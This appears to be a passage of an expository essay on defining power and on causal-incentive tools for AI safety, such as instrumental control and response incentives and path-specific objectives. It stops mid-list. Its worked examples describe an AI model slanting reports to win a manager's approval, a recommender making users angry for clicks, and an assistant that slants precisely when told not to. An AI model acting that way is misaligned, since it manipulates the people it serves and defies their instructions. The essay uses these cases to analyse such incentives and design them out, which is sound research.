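# Control Incentives, Responsibility Measures and Power over Others

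## What "power over others" was meant to say, and the causal models used to restate it

Power over others is the ability of one agent to change what another agent does. Political scientists worked on defining it formally in the 1950s and 1960s, and the problem has returned in artificial intelligence research, where people want to know how far a software agent can steer those who rely on it. Two kinds of formal tools are relevant. Incentive criteria identify in advance which parts of its surroundings an agent has both reason and ability to influence, while responsibility measures are used after an outcome to grade how far an action brought it about. Both are based on causal models, but neither was originally developed as a theory of power.

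Suppose an AI assistant writes a report on a proposal, and a manager reads it and then approves or rejects the proposal. The assistant can write a neutral report or slant the evidence in the proposal's favour, and the manager always approves if the report is slanted. Most people would probably say the assistant has some power over the manager. It is harder to say how much power it has, over what, and whether the answer changes if it never slants a report. The older definitions differ on these questions.

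### Dahl's difference between two probabilities

The usual starting point is *The Concept of Power* (1957), in which the political scientist Robert Dahl treats A's power over B as the extent to which A can make B do things that B would otherwise not have done. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, nobody thinks he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he orders them to turn at a junction where traffic normally goes straight on, and they turn.

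To put a number on this, Dahl compared two conditional probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that B does x given that A does w, and p2 the probability that B does x given that A does not do w. The amount of A's power, which he labelled M after the German *Macht*, is

M = p1 − p2.

One of his examples is a professor who wants a student to read a long book over the holidays. The student has about a 0.01 chance of reading it if left alone and about a 0.99 chance if threatened with failing the course, so M is 0.98. If a president's televised appeal raises the chance of a tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, M is 0.3. M can also be negative. If a son would otherwise stay at home but reliably goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, the father's M is −1. William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that this father still has power, because once he knows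 how his son reacts, he can ask for the opposite of what he wants.

M is only one part of Dahl's description of power, which also includes the base (the resources A can draw on), the means (what A does with them) and the scope (which of B's actions respond). His later encyclopedia article *Power* (1968) adds the domain, the people over whom A has control. For the assistant, the base might be the manager's habit of relying on its reports, the means is the slanted report, the scope is this one approval and the domain is one person. Dahl saw no way to combine all these into a single scale. He could get ten students to turn up for a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it arbitrary to say which of them had more power. Similarly, there is no natural way to rank an assistant's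 large M over the choice of a stationery supplier against a small M over dismissals.

Putting the assistant, a software agent, in A's place extends Dahl's definition. He confined power to relations among people and human organizations such as governments, mostly because he thought that was enough to study, and his encyclopedia article leaves out even a master's control of his dog. The extension is fairly mild because the formula itself does not depend on this restriction. It needs an act, the absence of the act and a response, and Dahl noted that M does not depend on what A intends.

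A more serious difficulty is that "would otherwise not have done" is a claim about what would have happened, whereas the formula p1 − p2 compares how often two things go together. Dahl knew the distinction between association and cause but deliberately avoided it, asking only for a time lag between A's act and B's response and some connection between the two. The time lag is useful in his example of a company president whose officers adopt his every new policy at once, where the head of sales turns out to have suggested each policy to him beforehand. But an earlier event is not necessarily the cause of a later one, and other writers of the period addressed causation directly.

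### Cause, outcomes and preferences

Herbert Simon, in his 1953 notes on the measurement of political power, proposed that "A has power over B" should mean that A's behaviour causes B's behaviour. He turned to causation because power, unlike correlation, ordinarily runs in one direction. He looked for that direction in the structure of a set of equations, where some variables can be solved for first and others only once those are fixed. In Simon's simplest illustration, as Riker gives it, poor weather leads to a small wheat crop, which leads to a higher price. The newsletter essay *Herbert Simon’s Causality* describes his method as finding causal structure through intervention and invariance, which is close to the modern approach. Riker objected that the wheat example takes demand as given, although demand also affects the price, so the "cause" depends on what the modeller chose to include.

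Simon also saw that anticipation makes the direction of influence harder to identify. If the assistant guesses what the manager wants to hear and writes the report accordingly, the manager influences the report, regardless of the order of events.

In 1955, James March treated influence as whatever makes a person's behaviour differ from what one would have predicted without it. His later measure, as Riker sets it out, compares roles by how far each can narrow the range of possible outcomes. In the advice case, a slanted report leaves one possible outcome, approval, while a neutral one leaves two. If we treat the manager's prior leaning as a choice of the same kind, a leaning towards approval also leaves one outcome, and no such leaning leaves two. Counting outcomes therefore gives the assistant and the manager equal scores. This may correctly describe who controls the proposal, but it leaves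 open whether either has power over the other.

Riker illustrates this gap with three people who have equal chances to determine an outcome and no way to influence one another. The Shapley–Shubik index, which scores each voter by the chance of casting the deciding vote, gives each of them one third, while Dahl's measure gives zero for every pair. Riker compared five formal definitions in this way, found at least four distinct meanings, and admitted that his first impulse was to banish the word. His more moderate advice was that anyone defining power should state which notion of cause their definition rests on. He also proposed his own formula, that power is potential cause.

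By 1966, March too had come to doubt the concept. *The Domain of Politics* quotes him calling power "a disappointing concept" that is of little use in models of complex social choice. If an observer infers A's power from A's tendency to get its way, then citing that power to explain why A got its way adds nothing. To predict or explain an outcome by A's power, the observer needs a way to establish that power without first seeing the outcome.

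Jack Nagel, in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), kept the causal reading but took the cause to be the actor's preferences instead of the actor's actions. He defined a power relation as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. This definition accounts for anticipation, since a boss whose staff act on his wishes before he voices them has power although he has done nothing. It also separates cases that Dahl's formula treats alike. Suppose a faulty template slants every report, whatever the assistant's objective is. The slant still influences the manager, so M is positive, but changing the assistant's objective would not change the outcome, so the assistant has no power on Nagel's definition.

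Between them, these writers set a reasonable standard for any successor to their definitions. It should supply:

1. A relation between agents, so that one can say who has power over whom and not merely who affects the result.
2. A counterfactual, comparing what B does with what B would have done had A acted otherwise.
3. A degree, since hardly anyone has all the power or none.
4. A scope, naming the actions of B that respond.
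5. Sense when the power lies unused, because a threat nobody has made, or a slanted report nobody has sent, may still matter.

### Structural causal models

The modern tools begin by making the counterfactual exact, using a structural causal model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes its form of this model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has four parts. The first is a set of endogenous variables, which the modeller wants to explain. The second is a set of exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, representing everything left out. The third is a set of functions, each of which computes an endogenous variable's value from its direct causes and its exogenous variable. The fourth is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. No variable may be among its own causes, even indirectly. All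 the randomness comes from the exogenous variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine every endogenous variable.

The advice case needs three variables:

- D is the assistant's report, 0 if neutral and 1 if slanted.
- I is the manager's prior inclination, 1 if already inclined to approve and 0 if not. It equals 1 with probability 0.4.
- H is the manager's decision, 1 for approval. The manager approves if the report is slanted or the inclination is already there: H = 1 if D = 1 or I = 1, and otherwise H = 0.

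An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. Intervening on D means replacing the function that normally determines the report with a constant, written do(D = 1) when the constant is 1, and leaving every other function unchanged. The manager approves with probability 1 under do(D = 1), and with probability 0.4 under do(D = 0), where approval depends on inclination alone. The difference is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is also Dahl's amount of power if the assistant chooses its report without knowing the manager's inclination.

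The same model describes single cases, because we can hold the background factors fixed and run the functions once for each report. A manager with I = 0 approves after a slanted report and rejects after a neutral one, while a manager with I = 1 approves after either. So 0.6 is the share of cases in which the report determines the decision, not the size of a small effect on every manager. If the manager would have approved anyway, slanting the report doesn't change the decision, and the assistant's responsibility is then a question for the backward-looking measures.

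### Influence diagrams and policies

So far D is a variable like the others. To treat it as a choice, Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops, and none leave a utility node. An arrow into a decision node also marks something the agent can observe before choosing.

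In the advice case, D is a decision and I and H are structure nodes, with arrows from D to H and from I to H. To add a utility, suppose that the developers reward the assistant for approvals, so that U = H, with an arrow from H to U. The diagram contains no function for D. The agent supplies it by choosing a policy, a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent may observe and can include randomness. Once the policy and the diagram's other functions and probabilities are specified, the influence diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work as before.

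If the assistant cannot see the manager's inclination, always sending the neutral report has an expected utility of 0.4, tossing a fair coin has 0.7, and always slanting has 1, so always slanting is the optimal policy. Adding an arrow from I to D lets the assistant know the manager's inclination before it writes. Always slanting still has an expected utility of 1, but so does slanting only when the manager is unwilling. Because these two optimal policies behave quite differently, definitions of incentive have to specify whether they concern one optimal policy or all of them.

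Changing the assistant's utility does not change the manager's part of the model. An assistant rewarded for accuracy will presumably send neutral reports, but do(D = 1) would still have the same effect on the manager.

Influence diagrams can also separate effects that pass through a person from effects that don't. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender system picks posts, the posts shape a user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine clicks. One can then compute how many clicks the post actually shown would get if the user held the opinions that a different post would have produced. This is a nested counterfactual, in which the value a variable takes under one hypothetical becomes the intervention in another. It separates what the system gains by changing the user from what it gains by showing something the user already likes. The advice case doesn't need this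 separation, because the assistant can affect its reward only through the manager's decision.

Representing Nagel's preferences requires a slightly more complex model. In the third post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give each variable an additional node for the mechanism that produces it. The assistant's policy and its reward rule then have their own nodes, so one can intervene on the reward rule and see whether the policy adapts. If the assistant is rewarded for approval, the manager approves with probability 1. If it is rewarded for rejection, its best policy is to send neutral reports, and the manager approves with probability 0.4. The difference is again 0.6, but the cause is now the assistant's objective. With the faulty template, the difference would be zero.

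### Where conditional probability and intervention part

Dahl's formula matched the effect of the intervention because the report was unrelated to the manager's inclination. If the assistant can see that inclination, the formula can overstate or understate the effect. The last row of the table changes both the assistant and the manager, who now ignores reports and follows the prior inclination.

| How the assistant chooses | Approval rate when slanted | Approval rate when neutral | Dahl's M | Effect of intervening on the report |
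|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slants only for a willing manager | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Slants only for an unwilling manager | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slants only for a willing manager, who ignores reports | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Dahl had met the case in the last row. He, March and a third colleague had ranked 34 United States senators by influence, using votes from 1946 to 1954. No record existed of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the senator's vote as a sign of it. Dahl saw that a senator who always guessed the majority correctly and voted with it would rank at the top, although we would ordinarily say that the Senate has power over him. He called this the problem of the chameleon. He thought it was easy to solve conceptually, by treating such behaviour as doing nothing and measuring only real attempts at influence, but that the data would be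 difficult to get.

The third row suggests that the conceptual side is not quite so easy. This assistant is no chameleon, because it slants the report exactly when slanting will change the decision, and so raises the approval rate from 40 to 100 per cent. Yet M is zero, and Dahl equated statistical independence with the absence of power. The more accurately the assistant picks the cases where slanting will change the decision, the less its influence shows up in the comparison. Dahl could reply that his example of the student and the book assumes that nothing else relevant has changed between the two situations. The formula gives the right answer under that assumption, but the assumption is causal and plays the same role as an intervention.

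Interventions also help with unused power. If the assistant always sends neutral reports, the probability of approval given a slanted report is undefined, because there are no such cases to condition on, but the effect of do(D = 1) is still well defined.

Nothing in a causal model shows whether it contains the right variables. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about agency in general. In their example, a man with a broken sprinkler has no agency in a model that contains only his sprinkler and his lawn, though he can still walk around his garden. Riker's complaint about the missing demand for wheat was similar. The assistant's effect on the manager was 0.6 in a model where the report was the manager's only source. Suppose that half the time a colleague's note also reaches the manager and cancels the slant. A slanted report then leads to approval with probability 0.7 and a neutral one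 still with 0.4, so the assistant's effect falls to 0.3 even though the assistant has not changed.

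## The forward-looking view: what an agent has reason and ability to influence

Developers will seldom know figures such as 0.6 or 0.3 before an assistant is in use, but they usually know many of the arrows in the causal influence diagram, because they chose what the assistant observes and what earns it a reward. The forward-looking view starts from the diagram and the objective, assumes that the agent is good at maximising its utility, and works out which variables such an agent has both reason and ability to influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess player, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. An onlooker can predict the attempt without knowing how the player thinks, provided the player is competent.

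This appeals to people building AI systems because they can spot a harmful incentive in the diagram and remove it by changing the objective before anyone uses the system. Estimating Dahl's measure requires a record of what B did after each of A's actions, and by then the influence has already happened. When a diagram rules out an incentive, that incentive is absent whatever the numbers turn out to be. Researchers still model agents this way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses causal influence diagrams to set out the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

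### The instrumental control incentive

The main tool is the instrumental control incentive, which combines reason and ability in one test. Take a variable X, and let X(d) be the value X would have if the agent made some other decision d. Then let U(X(d)) be the utility when X takes that value while the agent's actual decision stays in force everywhere else. This is a nested counterfactual, like the one about clicks and opinions described earlier. As Everitt and colleagues define it, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, given an observation o, if for every optimal policy

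E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In the fourth post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives using two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects everything else. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

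In the advice case, U = H and the manager's inclination is hidden from the assistant. The only optimal policy is to always slant the report, which gives an expected utility of 1. If the assistant instead sent a neutral report, the manager would follow the prior inclination, so H(0) = I. Replacing the manager's actual decision with that value lowers expected utility to 0.4. Because expected utility changes, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the manager's decision. It has none on the inclination, which is the same whichever report it sends.

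The observation o matters once the assistant can see the manager's inclination. If the manager is unwilling, every optimal policy slants the report, and replacing the manager's decision with the one they would have made after a neutral report lowers utility from 1 to 0. If the manager is willing, the swap changes nothing, because they approve anyway. So the incentive exists only when the report makes a difference. The 2020 definition in Carey and colleagues covers both situations, since it requires only that each optimal policy have some observation and some alternative decision for which the swap changes utility.

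Because the definition refers to "every optimal policy", an agent without an instrumental control incentive may still influence a person as a means to its reward. Suppose the assistant could also earn its full reward by filing the proposal under a category that needs no approval. Filing it that way is optimal and leaves the manager alone, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the manager's decision. But slanting is also optimal, and the objective doesn't favour either policy.

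### Reading the incentive off the diagram

These calculations used numbers, but the arrows alone are enough to determine whether the incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities compatible with the arrows produces the incentive.

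To prove the "only if" half, suppose there is no such path. Then either no directed path runs from D to X, or none runs from X to any utility node, because joining two such paths would give the path we assumed to be missing.

- If no path runs from D to X, the decision cannot affect X. For every setting of the background factors, X(d) equals the value X already has, and setting X to that value changes nothing.
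- If no path runs from X to a utility node, X may change, but utility cannot change with it.

Either way U(X(d)) = U in every single case, so the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive.

For the "if" half, suppose the path exists. We can choose the functions, so let the agent choose D from 0 and 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal policy is D = 1, which sends a 1 down the path and yields a utility of 1. Under d = 0, X would have been 0, and setting X to that value sends a 0 down the rest of the path, which reduces utility to 0. The incentive is present in this model, so the diagram admits it.

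The first half does not assume that the policy is optimal. When the path is missing, no policy gains or loses utility through X. This also covers the assistant that has another way to get its reward. Its diagram still has a path from the report through the manager's decision to utility, so the criterion does not rule out that some policy gains or loses utility through that decision.

Intention is a separate notion, although it requires the same kind of path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties it to the reasons an agent had for choosing its policy.

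### Wanting control without having it

An older concept, the value of control, ignores whether the agent is able to influence a variable. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing X's function as well as its own decision. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) based their first account of influence on this concept, which they called an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues found this too broad, because it implies that a chess program always has such an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although the program may have no means of doing so.

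In the example of the colleague's note at the end of the last section, the note sometimes cancels the slant, so the assistant can achieve an approval rate of at most 0.7. If it could set the manager's inclination directly, the rate would be 1, so the inclination has a value of control of 0.3. But the assistant cannot affect the inclination, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. There is one only on the manager's decision, because replacing that decision with the one the manager would make after a neutral report would lower expected utility from 0.7 to 0.4.

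People often describe the instrumental control incentive as value of control restricted to what the agent can reach, and this holds for the diagrams. Any variable on a path from decision to utility also meets the graphical criterion for value of control, which is a directed path to utility once we delete useless observations. In a particular model, however, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive but no value of control, because value of control measures what the agent would gain from more control. In the original advice case, the assistant already gets approval every time, so it would gain nothing from directly controlling the manager's decision. The decision therefore has zero value of control, but the instrumental control incentive is still present.

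Both are useful to know for safety work. When a variable has value of control but no path from the decision, the agent can't influence it now, but would have reason to if someone later gave it the means, for example by connecting the assistant to the manager's news feed.

### Response incentives and a person's hold on the agent

Response incentives describe influence from the person to the agent, the reverse of the direction considered so far. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision for at least one setting of the background factors. A response incentive on X exists when every optimal policy responds to X. The agent fixes its policy before the intervention, so it cannot revise the policy to account for it.

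For a response incentive to be possible, X has to reach the decision through something the agent observes, and that observation has to be useful. Usefulness is a question about information, which can travel against the arrows as well as along them. The test for it, d-separation, follows three rules about a variable W in the middle of a path:

1. In a chain, X → W → Y, knowing W blocks the path. Once W is known, X tells us nothing more about Y by this route.
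2. In a fork, X ← W → Y, knowing W also blocks the path.
3. In a collider, X → W ← Y, the path starts out blocked, and learning W (or something W affects) opens it. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated in general, but if the grass is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate the test with a fitness app that recommends a calorie intake. The app receives a step count and an estimate of walking distance, which it computes from the steps alone. Physical activity affects both the steps and the user's fitness, so the step count carries information about fitness. The distance estimate adds no further information once the app has the step count, because the only path from the estimate to fitness runs through the steps.

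The test checks whether each observation has an open path to a utility node that the decision can affect, treating the decision and all the other observations as known. If it has none, the arrow from that observation to the decision is deleted. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains after these deletions.

The short half of the proof uses the fact that some optimal policy ignores the useless observations. The agent can act as if they always took one fixed value without losing expected utility. If every path from X to the decision goes through useless observations, this policy does not respond to X, so there is no response incentive. For the other half, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, constructs a model in which the agent must respond to X. In the simplest version, a hidden variable S is 1 or −1 with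 equal chance, the agent observes X·S, where X is normally 1, and utility is D·S. The agent earns 1 every time by copying the observation. If an intervention sets X to 0, the observation is always 0 and no longer reveals S, so no policy can average more than 0. The decision must therefore change in at least some cases. Paths with colliders need a longer construction, in which further observations supply the missing signs.

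The advice case shows that a response incentive can depend on small details. If the assistant sees the manager's inclination, the criterion allows a response incentive on it, but always slanting remains optimal and ignores the inclination. If slanting reduces the assistant's reward by 0.1, the only optimal policy is to slant just for unwilling managers, which earns 0.94 on average, against 0.9 for always slanting. The assistant then has a response incentive, because this policy depends on the inclination.

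Suppose next that the manager can instruct the assistant not to slant its reports. If there is a response incentive on the instruction, the manager has some influence over any optimal assistant, but whether there is one depends on the objective. Assume that the assistant cannot see the inclination, that slanting does not itself reduce the assistant's reward, and that the instruction is unrelated to the inclination. If the developers reward only approvals, the instruction is a useless observation and the assistant loses nothing by ignoring it. If they also deduct a penalty for slanting against instructions, obeying earns 0.4 and disobeying earns 1 minus the penalty, so the assistant obeys only if the penalty is above 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5, the assistant still slants, even though the diagram has the same arrows as it would with a penalty above 0.6.

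A response incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent responds as the person asked. Suppose that only unwilling managers send the instruction, that there is no penalty, and that slanting lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, as before. The agent can then tell from the instruction who needs persuading, so its only optimal policy is to slant the report exactly when the manager has asked for a neutral one. Like the father whose son goes swimming when told to mow the lawn, this manager has real influence, but it works against the request. Carey therefore treats a response incentive on a shutdown instruction as necessary for safe behaviour, and obedience as a further condition.

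Developers sometimes want a system not to respond to a variable at all. Everitt and colleagues consider a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender affects neither. Gender is therefore useless for prediction and has no response incentive, while race has one through the school, even though the predictor never observes race. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute alone would change some predictions. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the path from race to the prediction.

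### Redesigning a recommender

The recommender from the last section is the best case for the forward-looking view, because its diagram helps us find both a problem and a possible remedy. The recommender is rewarded for clicks, and the user's influenced opinions lie on a path from the choice of posts to that reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest one way the recommender might act on this incentive. More emotional users may be easier to predict, and a system can make users more emotional by showing them emotive posts.

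In an invented example, posts are either calm or inflammatory, and a moderate user who sees mostly inflammatory posts becomes angry.

| Posts | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from an angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inflammatory | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Calm posts leave the user moderate and earn 0.5 in clicks. Inflammatory posts make the user angry and earn 0.8, so they are optimal. If we keep the inflammatory posts but give the user the opinions that calm posts would have left in place, clicks drop to 0.4. The system benefits from inflammatory posts only because they change the user's opinions.

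Carey's redesign rewards hypothetical clicks, meaning those the chosen posts would get from a user who had seen only inert content and so kept the original opinions. In the table, the system now earns 0.5 for calm posts and 0.4 for inflammatory ones, so it chooses calm posts. The influenced opinions still affect real clicks, but no path leads from them to the reward. The choice of posts should still affect the reward through hypothetical clicks, and it does, because the system has to find posts that people like.

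This is one case of a path-specific objective, which rewards an agent only for the effects of its decision along chosen paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the general method. The designers mark part of the world as a "delicate state" that the agent should have no incentive to control. During training, they compare each candidate action with a baseline action in simulation and count only the difference in the objective that does not come through the delicate state. The unsafe incentive may remain in the environment. Carey reports that this method lowered the rate at which a toy model of a recommender changed users' preferences.

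Nobody can observe hypothetical clicks, because the real user has seen the real posts. The 2021 version of the redesign instead used a separately trained model to predict clicks, and those predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts. One way to ensure this is to train the model on how each post does when offered on its own. Carey also points to work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer a user's underlying opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour, under assumptions about how those opinions develop. Both approaches need a fairly good model of the user to remove the incentive, although a causal diagram was enough to find it.

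### Influence as a side effect

A path-specific objective removes the reason to change the user, but the change may happen anyway. If moderate users in the table clicked on inflammatory posts at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the redesigned system would choose those posts on their merits, and users would still end up angry. Carey introduced the impact incentive for cases like this. There is an impact incentive on X, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy moves X further than some threshold from its baseline value for at least one setting of the background factors. The modeller chooses the baseline, the threshold and the measure of distance. (The definition as printed limits X to variables that do not descend from the decision. This looks like a slip, since the theorem about it requires that they do.)

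The criterion for an impact incentive is weaker than the one for control, because X doesn't have to lie on a path from the decision to a utility node. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node both descend from the decision. If X does not descend from the decision, no policy can change it. If no utility node does, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which changes nothing. When both descend from the decision, we can let X and the utility node copy the decision's value. An optimal agent must then choose 1 while the baseline chooses 0, so X changes.

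Suppose the developers reward the assistant only for a lively style, and slanted reports happen to be livelier. Approval then has no effect on the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the manager's decision. But every optimal policy slants the reports, and unwilling managers approve when they would not have under a baseline of neutral reports. The effect on them is the same as if the assistant were seeking their approval. Compared with a baseline of slanted reports, the assistant has no impact, so whether it counts as having one can depend on the choice of baseline.

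One response is an impact measure, a penalty that grows with the distance between X and its baseline value. In the recommender with the 0.6 figure, any penalty above 0.1 for a change of opinions would make the system choose calm posts again. Carey points out that once the penalty depends on the user's opinions, those opinions lie on a path to utility, and the system acquires an instrumental control incentive on them. It then has a reason to hold them at their baseline, even against influences unrelated to the system.

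Carey thinks designers sometimes want this, for instance if politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism and the recommender should work against them. Where users should be free to develop new interests, he prefers a path-specific objective. That seems like good design advice. But the result is awkward for the question of power over others, because the penalty meant to limit the agent's effect on people gives the agent a reason to manage what they think.

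### How far the diagram can be trusted

All of this depends on having the right arrows, which data on the agent's behaviour cannot always determine. Carey gives an example with two models in which the decision D sets W equal to D. Utility is W + D in the first model and 2D in the second, so W affects utility only in the first. Since W always equals D, every policy produces the same data in both models, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. With D = 1, setting W to 0 lowers utility from 2 to 1 in the first model and leaves it at 2 in the second. Even after observing the agent under every possible policy, a modeller would have to intervene on W to tell which model was correct.

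Everitt and colleagues reply that the arrows often follow from design choices. This is convincing for the arrows on the machine's side, such as what it observes and what feeds into its reward, but less so for the arrows that run through people. Nobody designed the path from posts to opinions, and it takes research to find out whether a certain kind of post makes people angry. Omitting an arrow is also more dangerous than adding one too many, because the criterion will then rule out an incentive that exists, while an extra arrow leads at worst to a false alarm.

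False alarms are common enough to be a separate objection. The criterion can rule out an incentive with certainty, but it can only show that one is possible, as the obedience penalty of 0.5 demonstrated. When the rules of d-separation leave a path open between two variables, the variables are dependent in almost all models with those arrows. Carey suggests that something similar might hold for incentives, but nobody has proved it. Until someone does, a path through a person's decision is a reason to look more closely. That is enough for a designer, but not for someone who wants to know whether an existing system has power over its users.

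They will probably also want a measure of strength. The criterion doesn't give one, and it isn't clear that the definition behind it gives the right one. In the advice case the two sides differ by 0.6, which happens to match the effect of the report on the approval rate. If the developers gave the agent ten points per approval, the difference would be 6, but the manager would behave as before. So the difference measures how much of the agent's reward depends on the manager, not how much the agent can change the manager's behavior.

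The gap is also difficult to measure, because it is the difference between what happened under one decision and what would have happened in the same case under another. No experiment can send the same manager both reports for the first time. Carey concludes that estimating strength from realistic data will require either extra assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test. For impact incentives, he suggests a definition that compares how often each outcome occurs under the two policies, which an experiment can measure, rather than comparing individual cases.

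### More than one decision, and people who adapt

The definitions so far assume a single decision. When there are several, whether the agent has an incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock with two dials, which opens only at 9 and 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because that dial now determines whether the lock opens. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does with the second. The question of whether an incentive exists therefore has four versions, depending on which policies we allow for the other decisions.

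| Version | The incentive must be present under | Incentive on the second dial |
|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | every policy | No |
| A-optimal | every optimal policy | Yes |
| E-optimal | at least one optimal policy | Yes |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one policy of any kind | Yes |

Each version implies the ones below it. One can therefore still use the diagram by treating every decision except one as an ordinary chance variable and applying the single-decision criterion. If the criterion excludes the weakest version, it excludes all four. If it doesn't, one has to say which version matters. The optimal versions are relevant for a fully trained system, while a system that is still learning may follow many different policies. An assistant that needs approval from two managers is in the same position as the agent at the lock, because it has no reason to try to influence the second manager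 once it has failed with the first.

Holding other decisions fixed is harder to justify when other people make them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to extend the single-decision analysis, but neither is fully satisfactory. The first treats all the decisions as one policy. This works only if a single agent makes them, and even then it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. The second holds everyone else's policy fixed, which ignores that people adapt. For example, an adversary who knows that the agent has better information may act more cautiously, so that the extra information leaves the agent worse off.

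The analysis can indicate an incentive that is absent or miss one that is present. As an example of the first error, suppose the manager learns that the developers reward the assistant for approvals, and so disregards its reports. The approval rate is then 0.4 whatever the assistant writes, so the assistant no longer has an incentive to slant its reports. But a diagram drawn beforehand would show a path through the manager's decision, and the criterion applied to it would still indicate that incentive.

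The opposite error appears in the actor-critic architecture, a common way of building learning systems. The actor chooses actions, the critic gives each action a score, and the actor's objective is to get a high score. In the actor's diagram, the action affects the state of the environment and the state affects the reward, but neither the state nor the reward has an arrow to the score for that action. On the single-decision criterion, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice it behaves just as if it had one, because the critic learns its scores by predicting rewards, so actions that lead to rewarding states score well. The actor's diagram omits this adaptation by the critic.

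Carey expects that criteria for several agents would correct both kinds of error. They could exclude some incentives by assuming that rivals respond sensibly, and reveal others that arise because agents react to one another's policies. He leaves the full analysis to future work. In the meantime, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest relying on the single-decision criterion only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change being considered. A manager probably meets this condition when reading a new assistant's first report, but probably not after reading a hundred reports and gaining some experience of how the approved proposals turned out.

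## The backward-looking view: how far an action was responsible for an outcome

Responsibility measures apply to a single entry in the record of what the assistant wrote and what the manager did next. If the assistant slanted a report and the manager then approved the proposal, they measure how far the slant brought about the approval. The result does not depend on what the assistant's reward was or how good the assistant is at earning rewards, so the measures apply to badly trained agents as well as competent ones. Responsibility also comes in degrees, which the graphical criteria for incentives do not provide.

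The measures are most useful when an outcome had several sufficient causes. If the manager was already willing to approve, comparing the slanted report with a neutral one shows that slanting had no effect. But many people would still hesitate to say that the slanted report had nothing to do with the approval.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, as in the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. The 0.6 figure in the advice case concerns type causality, because it describes the effect of slanted reports across managers in general. Responsibility for a particular approval requires actual causality.

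### Where the "but for" test fails

Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. In a structural causal model, we answer this by changing only the act and checking whether the harm still occurs. A slanted report to an unwilling manager passes this test.

The "but for" test fails when each of two causes was enough to produce the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the test. A slanted report to a willing manager has the same structure, with the report as the match and the manager's inclination as the lightning.

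A story by the philosopher Ned Hall poses a harder problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the "but for" test, although she obviously broke the bottle.

A usable definition of causation has to limit the contingencies under which we test whether an outcome depended on an action. Had Billy not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw alone, which seems to show that her throw was a cause. But the same argument would wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause if we supposed that Suzy had not thrown. The three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition differ only in how they limit the contingencies.

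### Three conditions for an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, start from a structural causal model and the actual values of its background factors. To test whether the event X = x caused an outcome, we divide the endogenous variables into two groups. The first, Z, contains X and the variables that carry its influence to the outcome. The second, W, contains everything off to the side. X = x is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

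1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
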